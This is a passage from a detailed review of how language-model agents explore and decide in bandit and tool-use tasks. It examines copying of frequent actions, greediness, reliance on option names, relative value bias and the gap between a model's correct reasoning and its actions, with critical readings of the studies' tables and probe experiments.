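Forcing the agent to try every arm at the start helped both models. This does not necessarily contradict the argument, because after one try of each arm, no arm is more frequent than another, so the small model has no dominant action to copy yet. If its next choice is a good arm, copying will keep it on that arm. Schmied and colleagues report how the forced start affected coverage and regret, but not whether the 2B model would then abandon a bad arm that had come to dominate its history.

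### Does pretraining cause the copying?

In the 2025 preprint, Schmied and colleagues inferred from these results that frequency bias "is an artifact of supervised pre-training", the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of existing text. In the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they said only that it may be such an artifact, and suggested insufficient model capability as another possible explanation.

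The weaker wording is right, because no experiment in the study isolates pretraining. The 27B model also learned by predicting text, yet it mostly avoided copying, so pretraining cannot be a sufficient cause. The group tested only instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained further to follow requests, so that stage could also have contributed. Their later training reduced the bias, but that doesn't show what caused it. A direct test would be to train models of the same size on text with different amounts of repetition and then run the repeated-action test on each.

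The argument for pretraining rests largely on a resemblance to imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by predicting what an expert did. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes until the light turns green, then accelerates. A program that always repeats the previous action predicts the expert correctly at every moment except when the light changes, but if it drives the car itself, it never starts moving.

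Wen and colleagues expect this "copycat problem" when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can recover past actions from its input. They measured it in six simulated robot tasks by training a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. In the hopping-robot task, the error in predicting the imitator's actions was about an eighth of the error for the expert's.

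An earlier experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trained identical networks on the same demonstrations but showed only some of them the expert's previous action. In the low-dimensional tasks, the others saw random noise instead. The networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In the video game Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better but scored worse when they played.

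The effect depends on the task. In *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024), removing past actions from the input improved results on simulated robot-arm tasks but made no difference in tasks with a fixed set of discrete actions, a category that includes bandits.

A Gemma agent meets one of Wen and colleagues' two conditions, since its prompt lists its past actions. The other condition concerns the training data, and the Gemma study does not measure how often Gemma's training text rewards repetition. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) shows that repetition alone, without rewards, can produce copying. Repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeated sentences became more likely in every model tested, so the tendency is probably general. The 27B model's results suggest that reward information can override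 it, which would make copying partly a matter of ability, as the published version allows.

### Greediness and copying in newer models

Some newer models show an even narrower pattern than Gemma 2's when the options are harder to find. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory search through 160,000 protein variants, each written as a string of four letters. The agent has 60 noisy measurements and can use each to test a new variant or retest an old one. It then names one variant and is scored on that variant's true value. The study used one computer-generated set of values and two from real proteins.

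On the generated set, two scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements on repeats, while Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94%. On one of the real proteins, Gemini 2.5 Flash tried an average of only 3.9 different variants per run, and DeepSeek V3.1 tried 2.4.

Karim and Keon then tested possible causes by giving these three models different kinds of help. A running summary of the measurements and an explanation of how the values were built each changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of ten untried variants cut the repeats sharply in all three models. On the protein where the models had tried so few variants, the list raised the final scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than 3 points on a scale with a maximum of about 8.8. Most variants do not work and the simulation rejects them, so the models seem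 to have run out of promising ones to suggest.

That explanation cannot apply to Gemma 2, because its prompt named every arm. Low coverage can have different causes in different tasks, and a list of options that helps in one task may already be in the prompt for another. Not all new models repeat measurements too often. On the generated set, GPT-6.1 Sol spent 44% of its measurements on repeats and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few measurements and often chose its final variant based on a single lucky one.

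Evidence about copying in newer models is less direct, since none of these studies repeats the Gemma test. Wang and colleagues, who found GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek sticking to one of two equal arms, fitted a simple learning rule to the choices:

new value = old value + A × (reward − old value)

Here A is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. In the game with equal arms, the fitted rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and the models almost always chose the arm with the higher estimated value, so an arm that got ahead early could stay ahead for a long time. But the rule has no separate term for repeating a choice regardless of reward, so fitting it cannot distinguish slow learning from copying.

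*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) includes a term for repeating earlier choices regardless of reward. In a two-armed game, models without extended reasoning did this less than people did, while DeepSeek with reasoning did it more. There was no consistent pattern in a harder game with four arms and changing rewards.

Longer tasks give some further evidence of copying. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that saw their full history with agents that saw only the last six rounds. Averaged over eight environments, the shorter history raised Qwen3-8B's score from 54.4 to 64.9 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 48.3 to 58.6. GPT-4o-mini gained only 1.4 points and did better with the full history in two environments. Wan and colleagues also found that the models attended strongly to matching positions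 in their own earlier responses, which is consistent with copying. But a shorter history also gives the model less to read, so the better scores alone do not prove that copying caused the lower ones.

Removing history can also cause repetition. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that make the same tool call twice and get the same result back. They took 300 histories from runs of Qwen3-8B and made a copy of each with the record of the latest completed call deleted. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record present and 48.8% with it missing. Copying alone would make the model repeat the call more often when the record is present, which suggests that many of the repetitions without it come from lost memory.

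Qwen3-8B repeated a call in 29% of runs even when it could see its full history, so memory does not explain all the repeated calls. When the harness summarised older steps to save space, the share rose to 57%, and in a quarter of all runs the model repeated a call whose full text was still in its context.

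## Bandits whose options have meaningful names

Greedy choice and copying both depend on the record of past rounds, but a language model also starts the game with beliefs from its training, and an option's name can trigger them. The largest Gemma 2 model tried more options when they were named with numbers instead of colours, although neither kind of name is informative about the rewards. Outside games, names usually are informative, so an agent that leaves an option untried may be relying on what its name suggests.

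### One game, four kinds of names

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung kept the rewards of a bandit the same and changed only the names of the arms. Each game has ten rounds and three arms, which pay 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main version, an arm always pays the same amount, so one try is enough to learn its value.

Some games name the arms with random strings such as "f4tjo5". Others use ranks ("Highest Reward", "Lowest Reward"), words of praise and blame ("excellent", "awful"), or names that call for everyday knowledge. In a farming story, the arms are "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". In a clothing story, they are garments that suit the customer's weather to different degrees. A third story just describes a bandit. Meaningful names are either helpful, with the best name on the best arm, or misleading, with the names of the best and worst arms swapped.

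Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite played each version ten times. The prompt listed each arm's number of tries and average reward. These are the regrets in the farming story, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

| Names | Qwen3 | OLMo | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
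| Ranks, misleading | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Kinds of land, helpful | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Kinds of land, misleading | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Praise and blame, helpful | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Praise and blame, misleading | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

UCB also scores 0.15, because it loses 75 of a possible 500 points by trying each arm once before staying with the best. The standard Greedy rule would do the same, so choosing the arm with the highest average is not a mistake in this game. An agent can go wrong only by leaving an arm untried or by ignoring what it has seen.

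Qwen3 gives the clearest evidence that names affect exploration. In the plain bandit story, it tried all three arms in every run when the names were random strings, but only one arm in every run when they were helpful ranks. Ten runs is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a consistent difference. Since Qwen3 explores when the names are uninformative, its low action coverage with helpful ranks comes from relying on the names. Judged by action coverage alone, this behavior would look extremely greedy.

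The same explanation doesn't apply to OLMo. In the farming story, it tried an average of only 1.4 arms even with random strings as names. Its regret of 0.47 is close to the 0.5 expected of a player who picks an arm blindly and never switches. Meaningful names hardly changed how many arms OLMo tried, but ranks and kinds of land largely determined which arm it stayed with. OLMo tried more arms, 2.5 on average, when the story described the task as a bandit problem.

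Gemini was close to UCB in most versions. The exception was the clothing story with misleading garments, where its regret was 0.56. It also did worse with five arms. In the plain bandit story with misleading ranks, it tried fewer than three of the five on average, and its regret rose from 0.27 to 0.60. Gemini could reason at any length, while the other two models had only 150 tokens, so the study doesn't show whether Gemini was less affected by the names because it is a better model or because it could reason for longer.

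### A good name on the worst field

Suppose a farmer's best-sounding field, Productive Grassland, yields 25 points per round, while Rocky Hills yields 50 and Arid Desert yields 75. An agent that picks the grassland first and stays there has 250 points after ten rounds. If it instead tries the other two fields once each and then stays with the desert, it ends with 675.

The 25 points do not contradict the name, because the agent doesn't know what the other fields yield, and 25 may be a good harvest. Suppose it thinks the hills yield either 25 points more or 25 points less than the grassland. If the hills are worse, the agent loses 25 points by trying them in round 2, since it can then go back. If they are better, it gains 25 points in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 225 in all. Trying the hills is therefore worthwhile unless the agent is at least 90% sure that they are worse.

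Staying on the grassland could therefore be a reasonable decision for an agent that trusts names strongly. If the names were the right way round, the same behaviour would earn the maximum of 750 points and beat UCB.

Gemini acted on such a belief in one run of the clothing story. The customer lives in a cold climate, and the arms are a flannel shirt (reward 25), a T-shirt (50) and a tank top (75). After six rounds, Gemini had tried the flannel shirt twice and the T-shirt four times. In its written reasoning, it called the tank top "objectively the worst choice" for cold weather and decided against exploring it. A round later it went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that the shirt suited the climate and that its true average might be higher. Gemini weighed exploration against exploitation, but it used the names to decide which arms were worth exploring.

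### Did the models revise their beliefs?

Some reliance on names is reasonable, because names are often right. *Semantic Bandits* cites earlier work by Monea and colleagues in which models learned more slowly without meaningful labels. An agent that ignored the words "Arid Desert" would waste many seasons on deserts. On this view, an agent may start with what the name suggests but should revise that belief when the rewards contradict it.

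We can check this using the study's regret figures after three and ten rounds. The table shows the average points lost per round, out of a maximum of 50, when the options have misleading names.

| Model and names | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 |
|---|---|---|
| One try of each arm, then the best | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3, kinds of land | 36 | 4 |
| Qwen3, ranks (farming story) | 48 | 31 |
| Qwen3, garments | 47 | 42 |
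| OLMo, kinds of land | 50 | 48 |
| OLMo, ranks (clothing story) | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini, ranks (bandit story) | 32 | 5 |
| Gemini, garments | 37 | 24 |

Qwen3's belief about land changed quickly, but its belief about garments mostly persisted. OLMo's beliefs barely changed. With ranks in the clothing story, OLMo chose the worst arm in every round of all ten runs. Gemini's later loss with garments roughly equals what an agent loses by settling on the T-shirt, as Gemini did in the run described above.

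These figures don't show whether the models ignored contrary evidence or never collected it. When the prompt was changed to include both a warning that names could mislead and an instruction to explore, OLMo tried nearly every arm. Its regret with misleading ranks fell from 395–500 points, depending on the story, to 85–125. Once OLMo had tried the best arm, it mostly stayed with it. Its main problem was therefore that it never collected the evidence against the name.

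Rewards below zero also led to more exploration. When the group subtracted 100 points from every reward, which leaves the differences between arms unchanged, Qwen3's regret with misleading ranks fell from 0.71–0.90 to 0.15–0.20. In a separate test, the group forced the first choice and varied its reward between −2 and 2. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch arms after a negative reward. Both models seem to have priors about what a good reward looks like as well as about which arm is best. The group suggests that these priors come from how people usually write about rewards in the training text, but did not test this.

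### Values that depend on the original pairing

Earlier work found a bias that names cannot explain, because the options were named with random letters. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo and other models eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The average payouts were $15 and $18 in the first pair, $21 and $24 in the second, $27 and $30 in the third, and $33 and $36 in the fourth. Individual payouts varied by about a dollar.

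The models chose between the two machines in each pair five times. The prompt then showed what both machines had paid, so the models didn't need to explore. Next, they chose between machines from different pairs, with all the earlier payouts still in the prompt. The revealing choices were between the better machine of a poor pair and the worse machine of a richer pair, such as one that paid $18 and one that paid $21. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the higher-paying machine in 30 runs.

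| Prompt | $18 or $21 | $24 or $27 | $30 or $33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Rate feelings about each machine first | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| Estimate each machine's payout first | 97% | 100% | 80% |
| History states which machine paid more, and by how much | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| History lists each payout separately | 87% | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 Turbo usually preferred a machine that had paid more than the one it was first paired with, even though it paid less than the machine it was now up against. The model can't have been copying its earlier choices, because the prompt did not record them. Writing something down before choosing was not enough to fix the problem, since rating feelings helped little, while estimating dollars almost removed the bias. This is fairly strong evidence that the model was comparing machines by the wrong quantity.

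A larger study the following year, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, used four models and five tasks. Adding comparisons to the history raised accuracy on the original groupings from 75% to 82%, but lowered it on the later test from 77% to 73%. The group also fitted simple learning rules to the choices. In the main rule, each payout first gets a subjective value:

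value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

The absolute value places the payout on a scale from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest payouts seen so far. The relative value does the same using only the payouts in that round, so in a pair the better machine gets 1 and the worse gets 0. The weight ω determines how much the relative value counts. The rule then moves its estimate for the machine part of the way towards the combined value, as in the learning rule that Wang and colleagues fitted. The learning rate was about three times as high for results that confirmed the current preference as for those that contradicted it. Finally, the rule usually chooses the machine with the higher estimate, with some preference for the one listed first.

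Even a small ω can reverse a choice. Ignoring the noise, payouts range from $15 to $36, so the $18 machine has an absolute value of 3/21, or 0.14, and the $21 machine has 0.29. But the $18 machine was the better one in its pair, so its relative value is 1, while the $21 machine was the worse one in its pair, so its relative value is 0. The $18 machine therefore gets the higher overall value once ω exceeds 0.125. Across all models and tasks, the fitted ω averaged 0.11 with the standard prompt and 0.26 with comparisons. At 0.26, the $18 machine scores about 0.37 and the $21 machine about 0.21. Reversing a $9 difference would take an ω above 0.3, which fits the first study, where GPT-4 Turbo chose better when the gap was large.

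A good fit does not prove that the models compute anything like this rule. A rule without relative values reproduced part of the bias, and fitted better in one of the five tasks. Touchard and Hayes, in *Can Visual Fixations Explain Context-Dependent Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that a learner that adds up rewards and pays more attention to the options it chose will also overvalue the winners of poor pairs. In their experiment, rules that mixed absolute and relative values still fitted best for 80% of the 50 students. This alternative explanation also seems unlikely for GPT-4 Turbo in the first study, since the prompt did not mark which payouts came from its own choices.

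Hayes and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 7B that had not been trained to follow instructions. When the prompt included comparisons, the model chose the machine with the higher relative value 91% of the time. A perfect player would do so 62.5% of the time, so the bias does not require instruction training. With the standard prompt, the model chose that machine 61% of the time, which shows no bias. Comparisons also made relative values much easier to detect in the model's internal activity, although Luo and Pan (2026) found in *Represented but Not Used* that agents can represent an action's value and still prefer a worse action.

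Later work gives reasons to doubt that models learn the way people do, or that current models share the bias. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) found that models matched people's average biases in repeated choices but, unlike people, reacted strongly to the most recent results. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that reasoning models choosing between risky options, unlike conversational models, were insensitive to the order of the options and to whether the prompt framed them as gains or losses. This suggests that reasoning models may also resist relative value bias, but neither study repeats the test with pairs.

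### Which repair fits which explanation

If a model explores too little because it trusts the options' names, replacing them with random strings should restore exploration. This worked for Qwen3, but it also discards useful knowledge (a study of map tasks, discussed later, tests the opposite change). Replacing names would not be enough for OLMo, which explored little even without meaningful names and needed an instruction to try the other arms.

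With ranks as names, that instruction raised Qwen3's regret by 78 to 90 points when the names were right and lowered it by 238 to 353 points when they were wrong. By these figures, the instruction reduces average regret if names mislead in more than 18% to 27% of games, depending on the story. The threshold should be lower in longer games, because the reduction in regret grows. The warning alone was less reliable. It cut Gemini's regret from 278 points to 90 when the options had misleading garment names, but raised Qwen3's from 138 to 225 when they were misleadingly named after kinds of land.

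A suitable fix for relative value bias is to have the model estimate each option's payout before choosing, or to list payouts separately. New names or more exploration would not help, because the machines already had random letters for names and the models saw every payout. Adding comparisons to the history to make it easier to read could make the bias worse.

Training is another option, but it needs suitable examples. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied small models trained by reward on groups of attempts at the same problem. A group could teach a model to abandon a familiar action only if at least one attempt did so and succeeded. OLMo never left the worst arm in its ten runs with misleading ranks in the clothing story, so training on those runs would have no successful switch to reward. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) trained models to cope with unreliable guidance,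 and its results suggested that building tasks around success despite misleading guidance mattered more than the choice between two reward formulas.

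## Correct reasoning followed by the wrong action

When Gemini went back to the flannel shirt, it acted on its reasoning, which relied on a misleading name. An agent with a knowing-doing gap already has the right answer but chooses something else, so more information would not obviously help.

The benchmark *BALROG* (2024) tested models on six game environments, including the dungeon game NetHack, and a qualitative analysis of the results found that the models failed to use knowledge they had. *LMAct* (2024), another benchmark, put up to hundreds of demonstration games in the prompt, and models still often failed to turn what they knew about a task's solution into good decisions. Schmied and colleagues point out that these games are too complex for the gap between knowledge and action to be measured precisely, so they designed a test in which the right choice follows from a short calculation.

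### The UCB test

Gemma 2 27B again played 64 bandits for 50 rounds each, or 3,200 decisions. The prompt told it to write down the UCB algorithm, compute the UCB value of every button and choose accordingly. The limit on each response was raised from 256 tokens to 2,048 to leave room for the arithmetic. The test covers only the largest model because the 2B and 9B models struggled to compute the values and put them in the required format.

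The reasoning counts as correct if the arm with the highest value in the response is also the arm with the highest true UCB value. The numbers may be wrong, since the model had trouble with logarithms and square roots. An action counts as optimal if it has the highest UCB value of all the arms, and as greedy if it has the highest value only among the arms tried so far. The table gives the results as percentages.

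| Reasoning | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Wrong | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The paper's text is easy to misread here. It reports that 87% of the reasoning was correct and that, even then, the model chose the greedy action (58%) more often than the optimal one (21%). These sound like shares of the correct cases, but the six cells add up to 100 apart from rounding, so they are shares of all decisions. Among the cases with correct reasoning, the model chose greedily 64% of the time, as the paper's introduction says, and optimally 24% of the time. (Dividing 58 by 87 would give 67%, but the top row adds up to 90.3, and the appendix gives yet another total, 89%.)

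UCB gives every untried arm an infinite value, so the optimal choice is always an untried arm while one remains. Once the agent has tried every arm, the greedy action is also the optimal one and is scored as optimal. Every greedy action in the table must therefore have happened while at least one arm was untried. In the typical error, the agent gave the untried arms the highest value and then chose the best of the arms it had already tried.

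Gemma 2 showed the same greediness in ordinary play. Schmied and colleagues call greediness and the knowing-doing gap independent failure modes, but in this test most of the gap consists of greedy choices. The test also shows, for the first time, that the model kept choosing greedily even when its own calculation had just favoured an untried arm.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

The group prints one full response from Gemma, written after it has tried blue four times and green seven times. Gemma gives blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47 and all the other buttons infinity, noting that it will explore those later. It then writes that green has the highest value and chooses green. It explains that the untried buttons are "highly prioritized for exploration" but that green's value is high enough to justify another try.

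In this example, Gemma makes its mistake when it compares the values. It writes down the wrong conclusion and then acts on it. Scoring the values as "knowing" and the button as "doing" makes this look like a failure to act on a correct conclusion. The published counts don't separate this error from cases where the model names the right arm and then chooses another.

A misunderstanding of infinity seems an unlikely cause. In preliminary experiments, the group told the model to prioritise untried arms and added a hint that an infinite value is always better than a finite one. They report similar results but give no numbers.

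The standard for correct reasoning was also low. As long as an arm is untried, a response can pass by giving it an infinite value, even if its values for the other arms are wrong. The formula Gemma wrote down gives about 1.58 for blue and 1.62 for green, so its value for blue was off by 0.4. At least 65% of the decisions came while an arm was untried, so the high rate of correct reasoning mostly shows that Gemma could rank untried arms first. It is much weaker evidence about whether Gemma could carry out UCB after trying every arm.

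*PaperGuide* (2026), a project on small agents that read scientific papers, reused the test with three arms. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps and then chose the right arm in 41.6% of those. Choosing an arm at random would be right 33% of the time. The 13.7% is lower still, which suggests that many responses contained no usable values. Fixing only the step from reasoning to action would leave most of this model's errors in place.

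### What a probe can show

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for a similar gap in tasks that involve other people's beliefs. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless asked, or it may represent the right information without it affecting the choice. The second explanation does not fit Gemma well, because Gemma was asked for the UCB values and wrote them down. Researchers investigate the third by looking for information inside the model.

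As a language model reads a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers, leaving the model itself unchanged:

probability = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum, b is a constant and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fit w and b to examples with known answers and then test the probe on new examples.

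If the probe does well, a weighted sum can extract the information from the hidden state. But the researchers used the correct answers to find the probe's weights, and the model may not compute an equivalent sum. Later layers apply their own weights to the hidden state, and if those weights are insensitive to the pattern the probe detects, the information has little effect on the output.

### Knowing when to use a tool

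*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the decision to call a calculator or a search engine. The researchers tested two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions from the TruthfulQA dataset. Each model first answered every question ten times without tools. If it failed a question even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model and question. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it.

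The models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did need, in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily in 38% of the arithmetic problems, while the smallest Llama model failed to call it when necessary in 39%.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both often worked, although the necessity probe was weaker on factual questions. They then traced the errors of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In most of them, the necessity probe was right but the model acted against its prediction, often even when that prediction was nearly certain.

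Cheng and colleagues also compared the directions of the two probes' weights. In the late layers, at the last token of the question, where the model determines its next token, the directions were almost perpendicular. They take this to explain why representing the need for a tool does not lead to a tool call. This is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give correlated outputs if the hidden states vary in a way that affects both.

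A more informative test let the necessity probe decide, with the software forcing a tool call when the probe indicated a need and blocking it otherwise. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the decision did not match whether a tool was needed. The middle column gives the percentage if the model never called a tool, calculated from the study's counts for the full datasets. The other two columns come from questions the probe was not trained on.

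| Model and task | Model decides | Never call | Probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6 | 14.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30.5 | 26.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8 | 40.6 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 28.7 | 27.9 | 15.9 |

The largest improvement was Qwen3-8B's on arithmetic, but taking the calculator away would achieve most of it. Llama's arithmetic result is much stronger evidence of unused information, because neither always calling the tool nor never calling it does nearly as well as the probe. The last column is also the probe's error rate. For Qwen3-8B, the probe was wrong on one factual question in five, so some of the failures there may come from missing knowledge.

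The probe may also be detecting the length of a problem rather than anything like the model's belief about its own ability. Harder arithmetic problems tend to be longer, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that such surface features make the need for a tool easier to detect. The model could represent a problem's length without relating it to its chance of getting the answer right.

### Beliefs about an opponent

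In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), the hidden information concerns other players. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated two-action games against an opponent that chose between A and B with fixed but unknown probabilities. The models also played a form of poker and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player has a secret role.

The failures began before the models chose an action. Probes usually recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models could state them when asked. But the probes were less accurate when a conclusion required several steps, and the beliefs they recovered followed the evidence less closely as games went on. Sobotka and colleagues call this the observation-belief gap.

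They then examined the step from belief to action in the two-action games. For each game, they calculated which action would yield the highest reward if the belief recovered by the probe were true. This action yielded a higher reward than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play. Acting on the recovered belief would have covered almost all of the remaining distance.

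So the models left useful information unused, but it was not always information about the opponent. In the prompt printed in the study, action B pays 9.6 points against 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 against 4.4 if the opponent plays B. B pays more either way, so a player can choose it without predicting the opponent's move. If the software draws all payoffs independently, one action will pay more regardless of the opponent's move in about half of all games. A wrong choice in those games is a failure to compare the payoffs in the prompt. The models also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning, and they tended to favour one letter over the other.

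Two further experiments tested whether the model's beliefs influenced its choices. In the first, the group altered the hidden states along the probe's direction to mimic a different belief about the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices towards the expected ones in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The beliefs therefore had a weak effect on the choices.

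In the second, they wrote the recovered beliefs into the prompt. This changed the models' actions a great deal but did not consistently raise their payoffs. If the only problem were that the models didn't use their beliefs when choosing an action, stating those beliefs should have helped more. The models probably also had trouble working out which action a given belief favours.

*STOCKTAKE* (2026), an inventory simulation discussed later, measures how much such failures hurt performance by comparing agents with a reference policy limited to the same information.

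### Does a reasoning mode close the gap?

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, compared what models say about tools with what they do. In one condition, the model lists the tools a task requires but cannot use them. In the other, it carries out the task with the tools available. The benchmark has 1,076 tasks, of which 310 depend entirely on tools, 398 need none and the rest are mixed. Its gap is a difference between two kinds of mismatch:

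gap = % of tasks with the right list but wrong use − % with the wrong list but right use

In the best-known result, Qwen3-235B's gap on tasks that always need tools fell from 42.58 points in the standard version to 1.96 in the reasoning version. The same two versions did very differently on tasks that need no tools.

| Tasks and version | Right list, wrong use | Wrong list, right use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
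| Tools always needed, standard | 43.87 | 1.29 | 42.58 |
| Tools always needed, reasoning | 4.31 | 2.35 | 1.96 |
| No tools needed, standard | 1.76 | 38.94 | −37.18 |
| No tools needed, reasoning | 19.85 | 13.57 | 6.28 |

On tasks that always need tools, reasoning raised the share completed correctly from 64% to 98%. On tasks that need none, the reasoning version more often recognised that no tools were needed, but still called them in most of those cases. Reasoning seems to have made this model more likely to call tools, which helps only when the task requires them.

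It is also doubtful that the standard version knows which tools a task needs. It scored almost 99% at listing the right tools for tasks that always need them, but it also listed at least one tool for 92% of the tasks that need none. A model that nearly always lists tools will look knowledgeable whenever tools are necessary. When it could act freely, it used no tools in 45% of the tasks that need none, so its lists were a poor guide to what it would do.

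Other reasoning models kept a large gap, such as DeepSeek-R1's 44.51 points on tasks that always need tools. On mixed tasks, GPT-5 listed the right tools and then used the wrong set 74% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rate was lower because it got both the list and the use wrong in 89% of mixed tasks, not because it was better at acting on a correct list. Its gap was exactly zero because the opposite mismatch, a wrong list followed by correct use, was equally common.

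### Other explanations for the gap

An apparent gap between reasoning and action could come from the software that extracts the model's answer. In the UCB test, the software takes the last action in the required format and plays a random arm if it finds no valid answer. Extraction errors and these random plays are unlikely to explain the main result. A random choice among ten arms would hit the greedy one a tenth of the time, while Gemma chose it in most rounds. In the group's ordinary 10-arm games, the 27B model with written reasoning also produced no invalid actions.

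Scoring errors could matter more for the 10.6% of "other" actions. Several untried arms can tie with infinite UCB values, and the group doesn't say how it scores ties. If the scoring accepts only one of the tied arms, choosing another would count as "other" even though UCB allows it. Even if all the "other" actions were good choices, the model would have acted on its correct reasoning in only 36% of cases.

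Another possibility is that the written reasoning does not drive the choice. Gemma chose greedily in 64% of cases after correct reasoning and in 73% after wrong reasoning, so its greedy choices depended little on whether the calculation was right. But the two groups of cases may differ in other ways, such as how many arms were untried.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* interrupted gpt-oss-20b as it reasoned about moves in a small maze, forced it to choose at each interruption, and recorded the probability of each move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text later announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled first, typically about 500 tokens earlier, so the announcement came too late to be the point of decision.

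The reasoning can still affect the action. Inserting reasoning from a different decision made the model's choice follow the inserted text. Editing the hidden states had much less effect, even though probes could easily read information from them. Reasoning also brought the model's moves closer to those favoured by its estimated beliefs and preferences, while probes became worse at recovering its position. It is still unclear whether Gemma's preference for a familiar arm forms before or after it writes the UCB values. Forcing a choice both before and after it writes them would help show which.

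A gap between knowledge and action can also appear because the test of knowledge leaves out something the decision requires. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) gives a condition for ruling this out: for each set of answers, at least one action must be correct in every situation that shares those answers. If an agent has to put an apple in the fridge but is tested only on what it is holding, the answer is the same whether the fridge is in front of it or in another room, but the right action is different. A wrong action after a correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the agent failed to act on what it knew. The UCB test meets the condition because the arm with the highest value is the right action.

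The study tested GPT-6.1 and 17 faster systems, most of them built to pick an action from a list without writing any text. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. GPT-6.1 had the highest share, but it answered all the questions correctly in 94% of situations, so most of its errors were bound to follow correct answers. It chose the wrong action in about 10% of those situations, compared with 30% of situations where it got a fact wrong, so misreading the situation still mattered.

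Stronger evidence comes from situations designed so that the facts do determine the action. Some models could read every fact and choose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both from the full record. When ordinary code combined the models' own answers into an action, accuracy rose to 96–100%. The models had the information they needed but failed to combine it, much as Gemma did when it listed infinite values and then named green as the highest.

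The same repair would suit the UCB test. Schmied and colleagues used training, but software could also read the values Gemma wrote and pick the highest. On the decisions in the test, this would raise the share of optimal choices from 22% to about 90%. But the benefit might not last through a whole game, because once Gemma had tried every arm, no value would be infinite and the choice would depend on Gemma's arithmetic, which was poor in the one response the group printed.

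## What targeted training repaired in Gemma 2

Schmied and colleagues found three faults in Gemma 2: greediness, copying of frequent actions in the smallest version, and a gap between reasoning and action in the largest. They then trained the model on its own games to correct these faults. In the smallest model, the training reduced greediness and copying, and regret fell too. The evidence on the gap between reasoning and action is much weaker.

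### Training on the model's own reasoning

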